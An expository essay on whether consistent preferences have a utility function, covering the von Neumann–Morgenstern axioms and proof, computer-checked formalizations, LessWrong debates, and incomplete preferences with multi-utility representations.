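# Whether every consistent set of preferences has a utility function, and what follows if it does

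## Lotteries, preferences and four meanings of "there is no utility function"

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. Its standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and prefers the option with the highest total. The assignment of numbers is called a utility function. Critics often object that "there is no utility function", meaning that people, firms or some particular mind do not have one. The usual reply is that anyone with consistent preferences has one, because the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the 1940s. They proved something close to this, but "consistent" has a technical meaning in their theorem, and "having" a utility function means less than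 it seems to. The objection also comes in several versions, some of which the theorem does not answer.

### Preferences over lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), illustrate their method with three drinks. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can't tell from this ranking whether she likes coffee nearly as much as tea or barely more than milk. To find out, we can offer her a choice between coffee and a coin toss that gives her tea on heads and milk on tails. If she takes the coffee, the step up from milk to coffee matters more to her than the step up from coffee to tea. We learn this from her choice between two options, without asking her how much she likes each drink.

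The coin-toss glass is a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with non-negative probabilities that add up to one. With the probabilities in the order tea, coffee, milk, the glass is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Plain coffee is (0, 1, 0), so certainties count as lotteries too. Lotteries can also be the prizes of other lotteries. A mixture of L and M with weight α, written αL + (1 − α)M, gives a chance α of playing L and a chance 1 − α of playing M. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the example of an agent with a 60% chance of playing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a 40% chance of playing (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The chance of the first outcome is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The theory treats the two-stage gamble and the one-stage list as the same lottery, so it doesn't cover someone who enjoys the extra draw for its own sake, unless the description of the outcomes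 includes that enjoyment.

Strict preference and indifference are both defined from one relation between lotteries, L ≽ M, which means that the agent finds L at least as preferred as M. The agent strictly prefers L to M, written L ≻ M, when L ≽ M but not M ≽ L. The agent is indifferent between them, written L ∼ M, when both L ≽ M and M ≽ L. These definitions allow for cases where neither L ≽ M nor M ≽ L holds. In such a case the agent may have a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. The definitions also leave open what a preference is. Many economists identify it with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains choice.

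Now give each outcome x a number u(x). The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

EU(L) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

We can find numbers for Ann by varying the chance of tea in the tea-or-milk glass until she is indifferent between the glass and a cup of coffee. Suppose this happens when the chance is three quarters. If we set u(tea) = 1 and u(milk) = 0, then u(coffee) must be 0.75, the expected utility of the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same procedure with holidays instead of drinks and traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. With these numbers, the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.725, so Ann should narrowly prefer the cup of coffee.

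### The four axioms and the theorem

That "should" assumes that Ann values lotteries at their expected utility. She may not, and then the procedure doesn't measure her utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with conditions on the preference relation alone. Textbooks now usually give four, the VNM axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N over the outcomes in question.

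- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Faced with coffee and the coin-toss glass, Ann prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* Preferences carry over along a chain: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Since Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above milk, she does not rank milk above tea.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with a common third, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged: for any α above 0 and below 1, L ≽ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N. Since Ann prefers tea to coffee, she prefers "tea on heads, milk on tails" to "coffee on heads, milk on tails".
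- *Continuity.* If L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle: there is an α from 0 to 1 with αL + (1 − α)N ∼ M. Some chance of tea, with milk as the alternative, is worth exactly a cup of coffee to Ann.

Independence can hold even though the value of one thing often depends on what comes with it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that the branches of a lottery exclude one another, so their contents cannot complement each other as goods in a shopping basket do. Milk goes well with tea, but a lottery between the two never delivers both. Continuity excludes an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, would be worth running for a modest gain. If Ann loathed milk that much, she would refuse to exchange her coffee for a 99.9999% chance of tea and a 0.0001% chance of milk, and no number on the scale from milk to tea could represent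 coffee.

The independence axiom needs its "if and only if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the condition in one direction only, from the original lotteries to the mixtures. Suppose someone prefers tea for certain to everything else and is indifferent among all the remaining lotteries, so that a 99% chance of tea is no better to her than a glass of milk. She satisfies the one-way condition and the other three axioms but violates the two-way condition, and no assignment of numbers to outcomes gives expected values that rank lotteries as she does.

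The theorem itself is short. Take a finite set of outcomes and a preference relation over all the lotteries on them. The relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for every L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Any other function v that does the same job is a rescaling of u, with v(x) = a · u(x) + b for some positive a and some b. A result of this kind, which takes an agent from conditions on preferences to a description of those preferences as maximizing some quantity, is a representation theorem. (The proof constructs u much as the questions about tea and milk did.)

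Because utilities can be rescaled, only some comparisons between them are meaningful. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 4 and add 1, tea, coffee and milk get 5, 4 and 1 instead of 1, 0.75 and 0. Tea has a third more utility than coffee on the original scale but a quarter more on the new one, so neither figure is a fact about Ann. On both scales, however, the difference in utility between tea and coffee is one third of the difference between coffee and milk. The numbers also do not allow comparisons between people. Two people with the same preferences over every lottery get the same utilities, even if one loves tea and the other dislikes all three drinks but dislikes tea least.

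Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are coherent in the technical sense, and the stock reply is true only if "consistent" means coherent in this sense. This requires much more than the absence of contradiction. For example, a person with no view about how two careers compare violates completeness without contradicting herself.

### From pleasure to an index of preference

Earlier writers thought preferences were about utility, so deriving utility from preference would have seemed odd to them. Pascal, in the seventeenth century, valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), objected that the same gain generally brings more utility to a poor man than to a rich one, and he proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's wealth instead. Bentham, half a century later, understood utility in terms of pleasure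 and the absence of pain. By the early twentieth century many economists had given up on measuring utility and worked only with the order of a consumer's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made utility numerical again without basing it on pleasure. They compared it with temperature, which began as just the relation "warmer than" and acquired a scale only as physics developed, and they held that probabilities could supply the scale for preference. For them, utility was "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and the second edition of their book, in 1947, added the full proof that their axioms guarantee such a utility.

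The old sense of "utility" is still in use. John Broome's *Lessons from economics* traces mistakes to economists' use of one word for two things. In economic theory, one option has greater utility than another for a person if and only if the person prefers it. People's preferences therefore maximize utility by definition, but it does not follow that utility is good for them. As Johanna Thoma points out in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, a theory that told people to maximize their own expected pleasure would make true altruism irrational, since nobody could rationally help another person if doing so made them less happy themselves. Defining utility by preference avoids this problem. If Ann prefers that her guest has the tea, then "guest has the tea" gets the higher number. Philosophers still disagree about whether the index also measures something psychologically real, such as strength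 of desire. Thoma calls those who think it does "realists" and those who regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences "constructivists".

### The formalism and its parameters

Much of the disagreement over utility functions comes from confusing two parts of the theory, the formalism and the parameters. The formalism ranks lotteries by their expected utilities. Before applying it, a user must set the parameters by deciding which outcomes count as different and assigning each one a utility.

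Suppose someone can choose between a total fortune of $100 for certain and an even chance of $50 or $150. Pascal uses the amount of money itself as the utility, so the two options tie at 100. With Bernoulli's logarithms (to base 10), the certain sum scores 2 and the gamble about 1.94, so the certain sum is better. Someone whose utility for money rises ever more steeply would take the gamble. All three compare probability-weighted averages of utility and differ only in the utility they assign to money. Bernoulli thought that his curve held for everyone, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows each agent a different curve, so a person who takes the gamble can be as coherent as one who takes the certain $100.

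The list of outcomes is just as open. "Coffee" may do as an outcome at breakfast, but if Ann minds whether she drinks it at eight in the morning or at midnight, a single entry for coffee is too coarse. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that the description of an outcome is incomplete if the presence of some further circumstance would make the agent strictly prefer that outcome to the same outcome without it. How finely a theorist may divide outcomes is contentious, because enough division can make almost any pattern of choice look consistent.

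None of this restricts what an agent may want. Lara Buchak, in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, compares the axioms with logic. Beliefs can be logically consistent and still be unreasonable given the evidence, and preferences can likewise satisfy every axiom and still be unreasonable. Buchak quotes Hume's example of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Hume held that this preference is not contrary to reason, and an agent who has it can still have a utility function.

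Evidence against one choice of parameters may therefore not count against the formalism itself. If people turn down profitable gambles or give money to strangers, they are not maximizing expected wealth, but they may still be maximizing the expectation of something else. Proving that some utility function must exist also doesn't show that it is selfish, wise, or simple enough to write down.

### What the denial can mean

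A person who says "there is no utility function" may be making any of four claims.

1. No function fits these preferences: they break at least one of the axioms, and no assignment of numbers to the outcomes ranks lotteries as the agent does.
2. A function fits, but one would fit any behavior whatever, so to say that it exists is to say next to nothing about the agent.
3. A function fits, but it is only an observer's summary of the preferences, and nothing in the agent corresponds to it.
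4. Functions are easy to come by, but no single one meets all the demands, moral and practical, that people place on it.

A person can hold several of these views at once, but not every combination. Anyone who says both that no function fits Ann's preferences and that a function would fit any behavior must be using a different list of outcomes for each claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem refutes only a critic who accepts all four axioms and still says that no function fits.

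## The case that every consistent ordering has a utility function

People who say that any consistent agent has a utility function usually mean that if its preferences satisfy the four axioms, some set of numbers reproduces those preferences exactly. The agent doesn't have to store these numbers, and nobody has to have worked them out. The claim has a proof, which is short enough to give in full when there are finitely many outcomes.

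### From the axioms to the numbers

Ben ranks the three drinks as Ann does (tea, then coffee, then milk), but he accepts some gambles that she would refuse. Ann would give up a sure coffee for a gamble between tea and milk only if the chance of tea were better than 75%, whereas Ben would do so for any chance better than 60%.

Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes, with ties where the agent is indifferent. Since there are finitely many outcomes, the ranking has a best outcome B and a worst outcome W, each possibly tied with others. For Ben, B is tea and W is milk. If an agent is indifferent between B and W, it is indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all lotteries, so we can give every outcome the same number and stop. From here on we assume that B ≻ W, and write G(p) for the gamble that gives B with probability p and W otherwise.

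The agent prefers G(p) to G(q) whenever p is greater than q, but proving this requires independence. For example, we can line up G(0.8) and G(0.3) so that both give B on the same 30% of the probability and W on the same 20%. They differ only on the remaining half, where G(0.8) gives B and G(0.3) gives W. By independence, the common part makes no difference to the order. Since the agent prefers B to W, it therefore prefers G(0.8) to G(0.3). For other values of p and q, only the sizes of the shares change.

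For any outcome x, B ≽ x ≽ W, so continuity guarantees a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and G(p). This p is unique, because the agent strictly prefers any gamble with a higher chance of B to x, and strictly prefers x to any gamble with a lower chance. We define u(x) as this probability, so u(B) is 1, u(W) is 0, and for Ben u(coffee) is 0.6.

We still have to deal with lotteries. Suppose a faulty drinks machine gives tea with probability 0.2, coffee with probability 0.5 and milk with probability 0.3. Ben is indifferent between a coffee and G(0.6), so by independence he will not mind if we replace the coffee in the machine with G(0.6). This replacement adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the probability of tea and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the probability of milk, which brings each to 0.5. So Ben is indifferent between the original machine and a coin toss between tea and milk. The expected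 utility of the original machine is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5, which equals the probability of tea in the coin toss.

The same thing happens with any lottery L. We replace its outcomes one at a time, each x by its equivalent gamble G(u(x)). Every replacement leaves the agent indifferent, so by transitivity it is indifferent between the lottery we started with and the one we finish with. The last lottery contains only B and W. Each outcome x has contributed p(x) · u(x) to the chance of B, and the sum of these contributions is the expected utility of L. In symbols,

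L ∼ G(EU(L)).

Every lottery is therefore as good as some gamble between the best and the worst outcomes, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the best. Hence L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), which completes the proof. A coin toss between tea and milk is worth 0.5 to Ben and a coffee is worth 0.6, so he takes the coffee. He would give up the coffee for a 70% chance of tea. Coffee is worth 0.75 to Ann, so she values the faulty machine at 0.575 and prefers it to the coin toss, while Ben is indifferent between the two.

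Anyone who objects to this argument has to reject a specific step. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes, continuity let us assign each one a number, and independence let us replace an outcome with its equivalent inside a larger lottery. We assumed nothing about what the agent wants, how it makes decisions, or whether it knows what utility is.

### Any numbers will do

The converse is also true. If you assign numbers to outcomes in any way you like and rank lotteries by the expected value of those numbers, the ranking will satisfy all four axioms.

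Suppose Dot values drinks by the number of letters in their names, so that tea gets 3, milk gets 4 and coffee gets 6. She can compare any two lotteries, because each has an expected number of letters and of two real numbers either one is larger or they are equal. Her preferences are transitive because the order of the real numbers is. For independence, we need only the fact that the expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities:

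EU(αL + (1 − α)N) = α · EU(L) + (1 − α) · EU(N).

If we mix L and M with the same N in the same proportion, the term for N cancels when we compare the results, and the difference between L and M shrinks by the factor α. Since α is positive, the difference keeps its sign, and the order stays the same. Continuity holds because a suitable mixture is easy to calculate. When L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, the weight on L that makes the mixture exactly as good as M is

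α = (EU(M) − EU(N)) / (EU(L) − EU(N)).

For Dot, a gamble between coffee and tea is as good as milk when the chance of coffee is (4 − 3)/(6 − 3), or one third. (If L ∼ N, all three lotteries are equally good and any weight will do.)

This direction doesn't require a finite list of outcomes, as long as each lottery involves only finitely many of them. A lottery with infinitely many outcomes can have an infinite or undefined expected utility, which is one reason some theorists insist on bounded utilities.

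The same argument applies to harmful agents as well as harmless ones like Dot. Suppose a doctor's utility is the number of people who survive an epidemic, and a saboteur's utility is the negative of that number. Whenever the doctor prefers one lottery to another, the saboteur has the opposite preference. Both satisfy all four axioms, and both maximize expected utility.

### What Ben's 0.6 means

We found Ben's utilities by fixing tea at 1 and milk at 0. Suppose that someone else arrives at a different function v which also ranks every lottery as Ben does. Since Ben is indifferent between x and G(u(x)), v must give them the same expected value:

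v(x) = u(x) · v(B) + (1 − u(x)) · v(W) = (v(B) − v(W)) · u(x) + v(W).

Ben prefers B to W, so v(B) − v(W) is positive. This makes v a positive affine transformation of u, which means u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Any such transformation of u also represents Ben's preferences, because it changes all expected utilities in the same way and preserves their order.

Ben's 0.6 for coffee depends on which drink gets the zero, so it doesn't mean that coffee is 60% as good as tea, any more than Ann's 0.75 meant 75%. Milk got the zero only because it was the worst drink on the list. Suppose the café adds dishwater, and Ben is indifferent between milk and a coin toss between tea and dishwater. If dishwater now gets the zero and tea stays at 1, milk moves up to 0.5 and coffee to 0.8, though Ben's attitude to coffee and tea hasn't changed. On both scales the step from milk to coffee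 is one and a half times the step from coffee to tea, and that ratio describes how Ben trades chances of one drink against chances of another.

An arithmetical slip in Li's paper illustrates how little freedom there is in choosing the numbers. A traveler has utilities of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village. Li multiplies by 4 and adds 1 to get an equivalent set, but gives 5, 3.5 and 1, when the middle number should be 3.8. The mistaken numbers still rank the three trips correctly, but they misjudge some gambles between Paris and the village. With 3.8, the traveler is indifferent between Rome and a 70% chance of Paris, while with 3.5 she is indifferent at 62.5%. If she is offered a 65% chance of Paris, she should keep the trip to Rome, but the mistaken numbers imply that she should gamble.

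### The same ranking, different gambles

Li's slip would not matter if we cared only about sure outcomes, because any numbers in the right order represent a ranking of them. We could square Ben's utilities to get 1, 0.36 and 0, and the ranking of tea, coffee and milk would stay the same. But a person with the squared utilities prefers the coin toss (0.5) to the coffee (0.36), and Ben does not. Coffee can take any value strictly between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. Someone who values it at 0.99 would swap it for a gamble between tea and milk only if the chance of tea were above 99%, while someone who values it at 0.01 would accept any chance above 1%.

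Two agents can rank certain outcomes the same way and still rank gambles differently. Joe Carlsmith's essay series *On expected utility* discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Suppose two agents both prefer saving more lives to saving fewer. If the first agent's utility is the number of lives saved, the gamble has an expected utility of 10 and the certain rescue 1, so this agent prefers the gamble. If the second agent assigns a utility of 0 to saving nobody, 0.02 to saving one person and 1 to saving a thousand, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.01 and the certain rescue 0.02, so this agent prefers the certain rescue. Carlsmith thinks we should take the gamble and offers three arguments for it. He needs these arguments because, by his account, expected utility theory makes a person's choices consistent without settling what is "worth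 it".

Defenders of the theorem sometimes miss that it does not require neutrality about risk. Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, originally wrote of maximizing expected *value*, and corrected the wording after Karthik Tadepalli pointed out in the comments that this would mean being risk-neutral. Grilo still rejects risk aversion about welfare, because he sees no reason why an additional unit of welfare should count for less when there is already a lot of it. That may be right, but it is a view about the value of welfare and does not follow from the four axioms.

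### Two computer-checked proofs

Li's paper is mainly an attempt to put the theorem beyond doubt by writing the axioms and the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is similar to the one above. Li proves that mixing a lottery with a worse one makes it worse, that a mixture improves as the better lottery's share grows, and that each intermediate lottery is equivalent to exactly one gamble between the best and worst lotteries. Li uses these results to prove that a utility function exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Li also proves part of the converse, namely that any ranking by expected utility satisfies independence.

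Li's axioms, however, have a flaw. The continuity axiom applies whenever L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, and it requires some mixture of L and N to be strictly better than M and another to be strictly worse. If M is L itself, some mixture of L with the inferior N must be strictly better than L, which contradicts Li's own result about dilution. This contradiction arises whenever an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, so the axioms, and therefore the existence theorem, apply only to agents who are indifferent between all lotteries. The computer check of the proof is still correct, but it confirms only that the theorem follows from the axioms, not that the axioms are the ones Li had in mind. An easy repair is to assume L ≻ M ≻ N and deal with ties separately.

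The theorem doesn't depend on this version. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, had already proved it in Isabelle, another system for checking proofs by computer. They assume continuity in the form used above and prove the theorem in both directions for a finite set of outcomes. They prove less than Li about uniqueness, showing only that we may multiply utilities by a positive number, but the few lines of algebra about Ben's 0.6 prove the rest.

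Li has since moved on to a related theorem about options with several components whose utilities add together. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) include each major step they have not derived as a named assumption in the theorem's statement, so that a reader can see what the result depends on.

### Which axiom fails?

The theorem is an "if and only if", so if no utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent breaks at least one of the axioms. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, gives this as the first step of a well-known argument for maximizing expected utility. The next step is the claim that anyone who breaks an axiom is open to a money pump. If we find the axioms compelling, we should therefore expect anyone who says "there is no utility function" to name an axiom the agent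 breaks, and preferably to give an example of a choice that breaks it.

In 2014 Qiaochu Yuan published a short post called *Against utility functions* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Yuan argued that in human ethics, a utility function was at best "an occasionally useful metaphor", and at worst led people to think that they knew their own utility function and to do bizarre things as a result. One reader replied that a utility function was more than a metaphor, because it was "the structure any consistent preference ordering that respects probability must have".

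Another commenter explained why this is a substantial claim about an agent. There are far more ways to order lotteries than to assign numbers to outcomes, so coherence rules out most orderings. It also lets us infer some preferences from others. With ten outcomes, once we know which is best and which is worst, we need only the utilities of the other eight to work out the agent's preference between any two of infinitely many lotteries. Suppose Ben likes tea best and a third drink least, and is indifferent between coffee and a lottery with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of the third drink. We can then work out the rest of his preferences about lotteries over the three drinks.

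Yuan thought the theorem much weaker than it looks, and listed what he called its hidden assumptions. He said the agent must know probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision, compute the utilities in time to act on them, and make a single plan at the beginning of time for how it will behave for eternity. The defenders answered that these are requirements for building an agent that decides by calculating with an explicit utility function, and that the theorem assumes none of them. They said Yuan was confusing a mathematical structure with one way of using it.

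The defenders were right about calculation. The proof doesn't require Ben to multiply anything. He could choose by instinct, and if his instincts satisfied the axioms, the utilities would still exist. Yuan's point about precision is harder to dismiss. The probabilities in the theorem's lotteries are given, so Ben doesn't have to estimate them, but he does need a definite attitude to every lottery. Continuity requires an exact probability of tea at which he is indifferent between the coffee and the gamble. If he clearly refuses a 55% chance of tea, clearly accepts 65%, and has no settled view in between, he fails the axioms as they stand.

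One commenter answered the objection about planning for eternity by pointing out that we can always replace a series of decisions with one decision about a complete plan, which specifies what to do in response to every piece of news that might arrive. The theorem then applies to plans. However, the number of plans grows very quickly. Someone who will hear one of ten weather forecasts and then decide whether to take an umbrella has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plans, and with twenty possible forecasts there are more than a million. The commenter admitted that the computation could become enormous and claimed only a mathematical equivalence. Yuan replied that humans don't choose this way even approximately, and that a theory of morality should ultimately tell us what to do, which requires somebody to do the calculation.

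Someone can accept that coherent preferences always have a utility function and still think it hopeless to look for their own. Nuño Sempere takes roughly this position in the comments on Grilo's post. He is very sympathetic to the theorem but complains that it is not constructive. The probability at which a person is indifferent exists, but the person may have no way to find it. Sempere estimates that extracting a utility function for n outcomes takes on the order of n log n comparisons, or about ten thousand for a thousand outcomes. He treats the theorem as describing the values of an agent with vast computing power, and thinks the rest of us are often better off with rules of thumb.

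It is also easy to think an agent has broken an axiom when it hasn't. In the LessWrong debate, one participant described a robot car whose goal is to drive as many miles as possible. It needs fuel when its tank is empty but has no use for fuel when the tank is full. A list of its choices that recorded only "fuel" and "no fuel" would look inconsistent, but the car always prefers more miles. To show that an axiom fails, a critic has to find a conflict that remains once we describe the outcomes as the agent sees them.

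The defenders need not claim that everyone has a utility function. A reader of another LessWrong post, *Why you must maximize expected utility*, asked why it wasn't called "Why you *already* maximize expected utility", since a person who seems to be avoiding risk with money may just be maximizing some less obvious function. The reply was that most people's preferences violate the conditions of the theorem, so they aren't maximizing the expected value of anything. For example, they may change their minds about a choice when someone describes the same probabilities and outcomes in different words. On this view, a person has a utility function only if her preferences meet the theorem's conditions, and if they don't, the fault lies with her preferences.

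That last step assumes that the axioms are worth obeying. Grilo thinks all four are self-evident. He defends completeness by saying that we have to compare options: if you give your money to one charity when you could have given it to another, you imply that the first donation is at least as good. He defends continuity with a gamble that pays either $1 or $100. As the chance of the $100 rises from zero to certainty, he argues, the gamble must at some point become as good as a sure $10. As for independence, he can't see how adding the same possibility to both of two lotteries could change his assessment of them.

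The people who answered him named axioms, as the challenge required. Anthony DiGiovanni named completeness. He agreed that we have to pick one charity or the other, but said this doesn't tell us whether it is rational to prefer the first, to prefer the second, to be exactly indifferent, or none of these. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, Grilo gets completeness almost automatically, but choices made under compulsion may not be transitive or satisfy independence. If a preference is a judgment, having to choose doesn't mean we have one.

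Michael St. Jules had some sympathy for rejecting any of the axioms except perhaps transitivity. Some suffering might be infinitely worse than lesser harms, which would violate continuity, and considering small sums of money does little to rule that out. Some values might have no common measure, which would violate completeness, and some kinds of caution about risk conflict with independence. Someone with lexicographic preferences, who considers a second value only to break ties in the first, gives up continuity but may keep the other axioms. A *Math appendix* to the LessWrong post on why you must maximize expected utility derives results for such preferences. Giving up independence is more serious, because we can then no longer assume that the agent will be indifferent when we replace an outcome with its equivalent gamble.

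## The case that reasonable preferences can break the axioms

Anthony DiGiovanni's doubt about completeness, which he raised against Grilo, is more than sixty years old. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents who cannot compare every pair of options. In a passage quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Aumann says that the other axioms are also inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but that completeness is the one he finds hard to accept even as a norm.

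A critic who says "there is no utility function" and means it literally has to follow Aumann in talking about norms. Defenders of the theorem already accept that careless people break the axioms. It is harder to show that a person could see exactly which axiom her preferences break and still have good reason to keep them. (Whether somebody could take her money as a result is a separate question.)

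### Preferential gaps

Some gaps in a person's preferences are just questions she hasn't considered. Thoma gives the example of a lifelong resident of Germany who has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming, because the question has never occurred to her. She might form one after an afternoon's reading. Thoma also discusses Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. Unlike the German resident, he may think long and hard and still have no preference, because he has no common measure for the two duties.

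Someone who prefers neither of two options isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Suppose Clara can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If the choice were between two pots of ten dollar bills, an extra dollar in one of them would settle it. But when we add a dollar to the egg, Clara still doesn't prefer it to the album. She does prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg without it, so if she were indifferent between the plain egg and the album, transitivity would make her prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Since she doesn't, she was never indifferent. She has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

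Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz called insensitivity to improvements the "mark of incommensurability" (quoted in Francis and Gustafsson 2025, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*), and Ruth Chang is among those who have argued that whole lives can be incomparable in this way. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) describes Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Even if she imagines both lives in complete detail, neither seems better, and another $1,000 of salary in one of them doesn't change that.

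Clara may have to choose, like Grilo's donor, but she can flip a coin whether she values the two things equally or cannot compare them. Defining her preferences by her choices doesn't help either. Suppose she sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, whether or not the egg comes with a dollar, but always picks the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. If we count picking both ways as indifference, she is indifferent between the album and either version of the egg, but prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences are now complete but not transitive, so there is still no utility function that fits them.

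Some comparisons don't correspond to a possible choice. Thoma borrows an example from John Broome that compares an orange with "an apple when the alternative is a banana". Nobody can offer Clara a choice between these, because if one option is an orange, the alternative to the apple isn't a banana. If we describe outcomes this finely, completeness still requires her to have a preference between them.

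### Several functions in place of one

Clara does have some definite preferences. She knows that she wants the dollar, and she would give up either object to save her house. Aumann showed that preferences with gaps, if they meet suitable versions of the other conditions, have a utility function in a weaker, one-way sense: whenever the agent prefers L to M, the function gives L the higher expected utility. But a higher expected utility does not always mean that the agent has a preference. Any such function must put the egg above the album, below it or level with it, even though Clara neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

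In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok removed this defect by using a set of functions. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give the rule for a finite list of outcomes. There is a set U of functions such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function u in U.

This is a multi-utility representation. It requires transitivity, independence and a form of continuity suited to incomplete preferences. It also requires that every lottery be at least as preferred as itself, which completeness would have guaranteed. If the set contains only one utility function, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation.

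Two utility functions are enough to represent Clara's preferences. The first gives more weight to the egg and the second to the album. We can also offer her an antique watch.

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 6 | 4 |
| Egg and $1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Album | 4 | 6 |
| Album and $1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Watch | 4.5 | 4.5 |

One function gives the egg a higher value than the album and the other gives it a lower one, so Clara has no preference between them. The same is true when the egg comes with a dollar. But both functions give the egg with a dollar a higher value than the egg alone, so she prefers the egg with the dollar. Adding any weighted average of the two functions to the set would not change her preferences, because when both functions give one option a higher value than another, their average does too.

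*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes an interpretation on which the unanimous verdicts are the preferences a person feels confident about. Another reading starts from a weaker norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person *could* complete her preferences without breaking the other rules of rationality. Clara meets this requirement, since she could adopt either column and ignore the other. But she hasn't done so, and anyone who predicted from the first column alone that she would reliably take the egg would be wrong.

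### Vagueness and ignorance

Broome argues that apparent gaps like Clara's are cases of vagueness. Suppose we keep adding money to the egg. With one dollar it isn't better than the album, and with ten million dollars it is, but surely no particular dollar makes the difference. So for some sums it is indefinite whether the egg and the money are better than the album. But if there really is a gap, it is false at those sums that the album is better. Broome's principle is that if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better. The egg and the money are therefore better than the album at those sums, which contradicts the claim that this was indefinite. We can escape the contradiction by accepting a sharp boundary, or by denying that there is any range of sums in which it is false that either is better. Broome does the second, and holds that throughout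 the middle range it is indefinite which is better.

The principle is open to doubt, because an indefinite claim doesn't obviously become true when its rival is false. But even if Broome is right, Clara doesn't have a single utility function. Each way of making her vague preferences precise satisfies completeness and yields a utility function. Nothing about Clara makes one of these functions hers, so we still need the whole set to describe her.

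Clara may have a complete ranking and not know what it is. An extra dollar would then leave her as unsure as before, so her failure to respond to it doesn't prove that her preferences have a gap. But an expected utility maximizer who is unsure of her tastes can still average over the possibilities. Suppose Clara thinks that each column is equally likely to be correct, and that the two use the same scale. The egg and the album both score 5 on average, so she should take the egg if it comes with a dollar. If she thinks one column is more likely than the other, she should prefer one of the objects even without the dollar. So if she were only unsure of her ranking, she would still have complete preferences about what to choose, and she doesn't.

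### Gambles between things that Clara cannot compare

A set of functions also has to guide choices between gambles, and some of the results look odd. Suppose a coin toss will give Clara the egg on heads and the album on tails. We offer to swap this for a second gamble on the same toss, which would give her the album and a dollar on heads and the egg and a dollar on tails. Both functions value the first gamble at 5 and the second at 5.1, so by the unanimity rule she prefers the second. Yet she can be certain that, however the coin lands, she won't prefer what the second gamble gives her to what the first would have given her. On heads, for example, she gets the album and a dollar instead of the egg, and she has no preference between those. It is therefore unclear why she should prefer the second gamble before the toss.

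Caspar Hare introduced this puzzle in 2010, under the name "opaque sweetening". Some philosophers have concluded that Clara may be neutral between the two gambles, because she would be neutral if she knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the second. They point out that we can't always copy the attitudes of our better-informed selves. If one ticket wins a dollar on heads and another on tails, we should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though we know we won't be afterwards.

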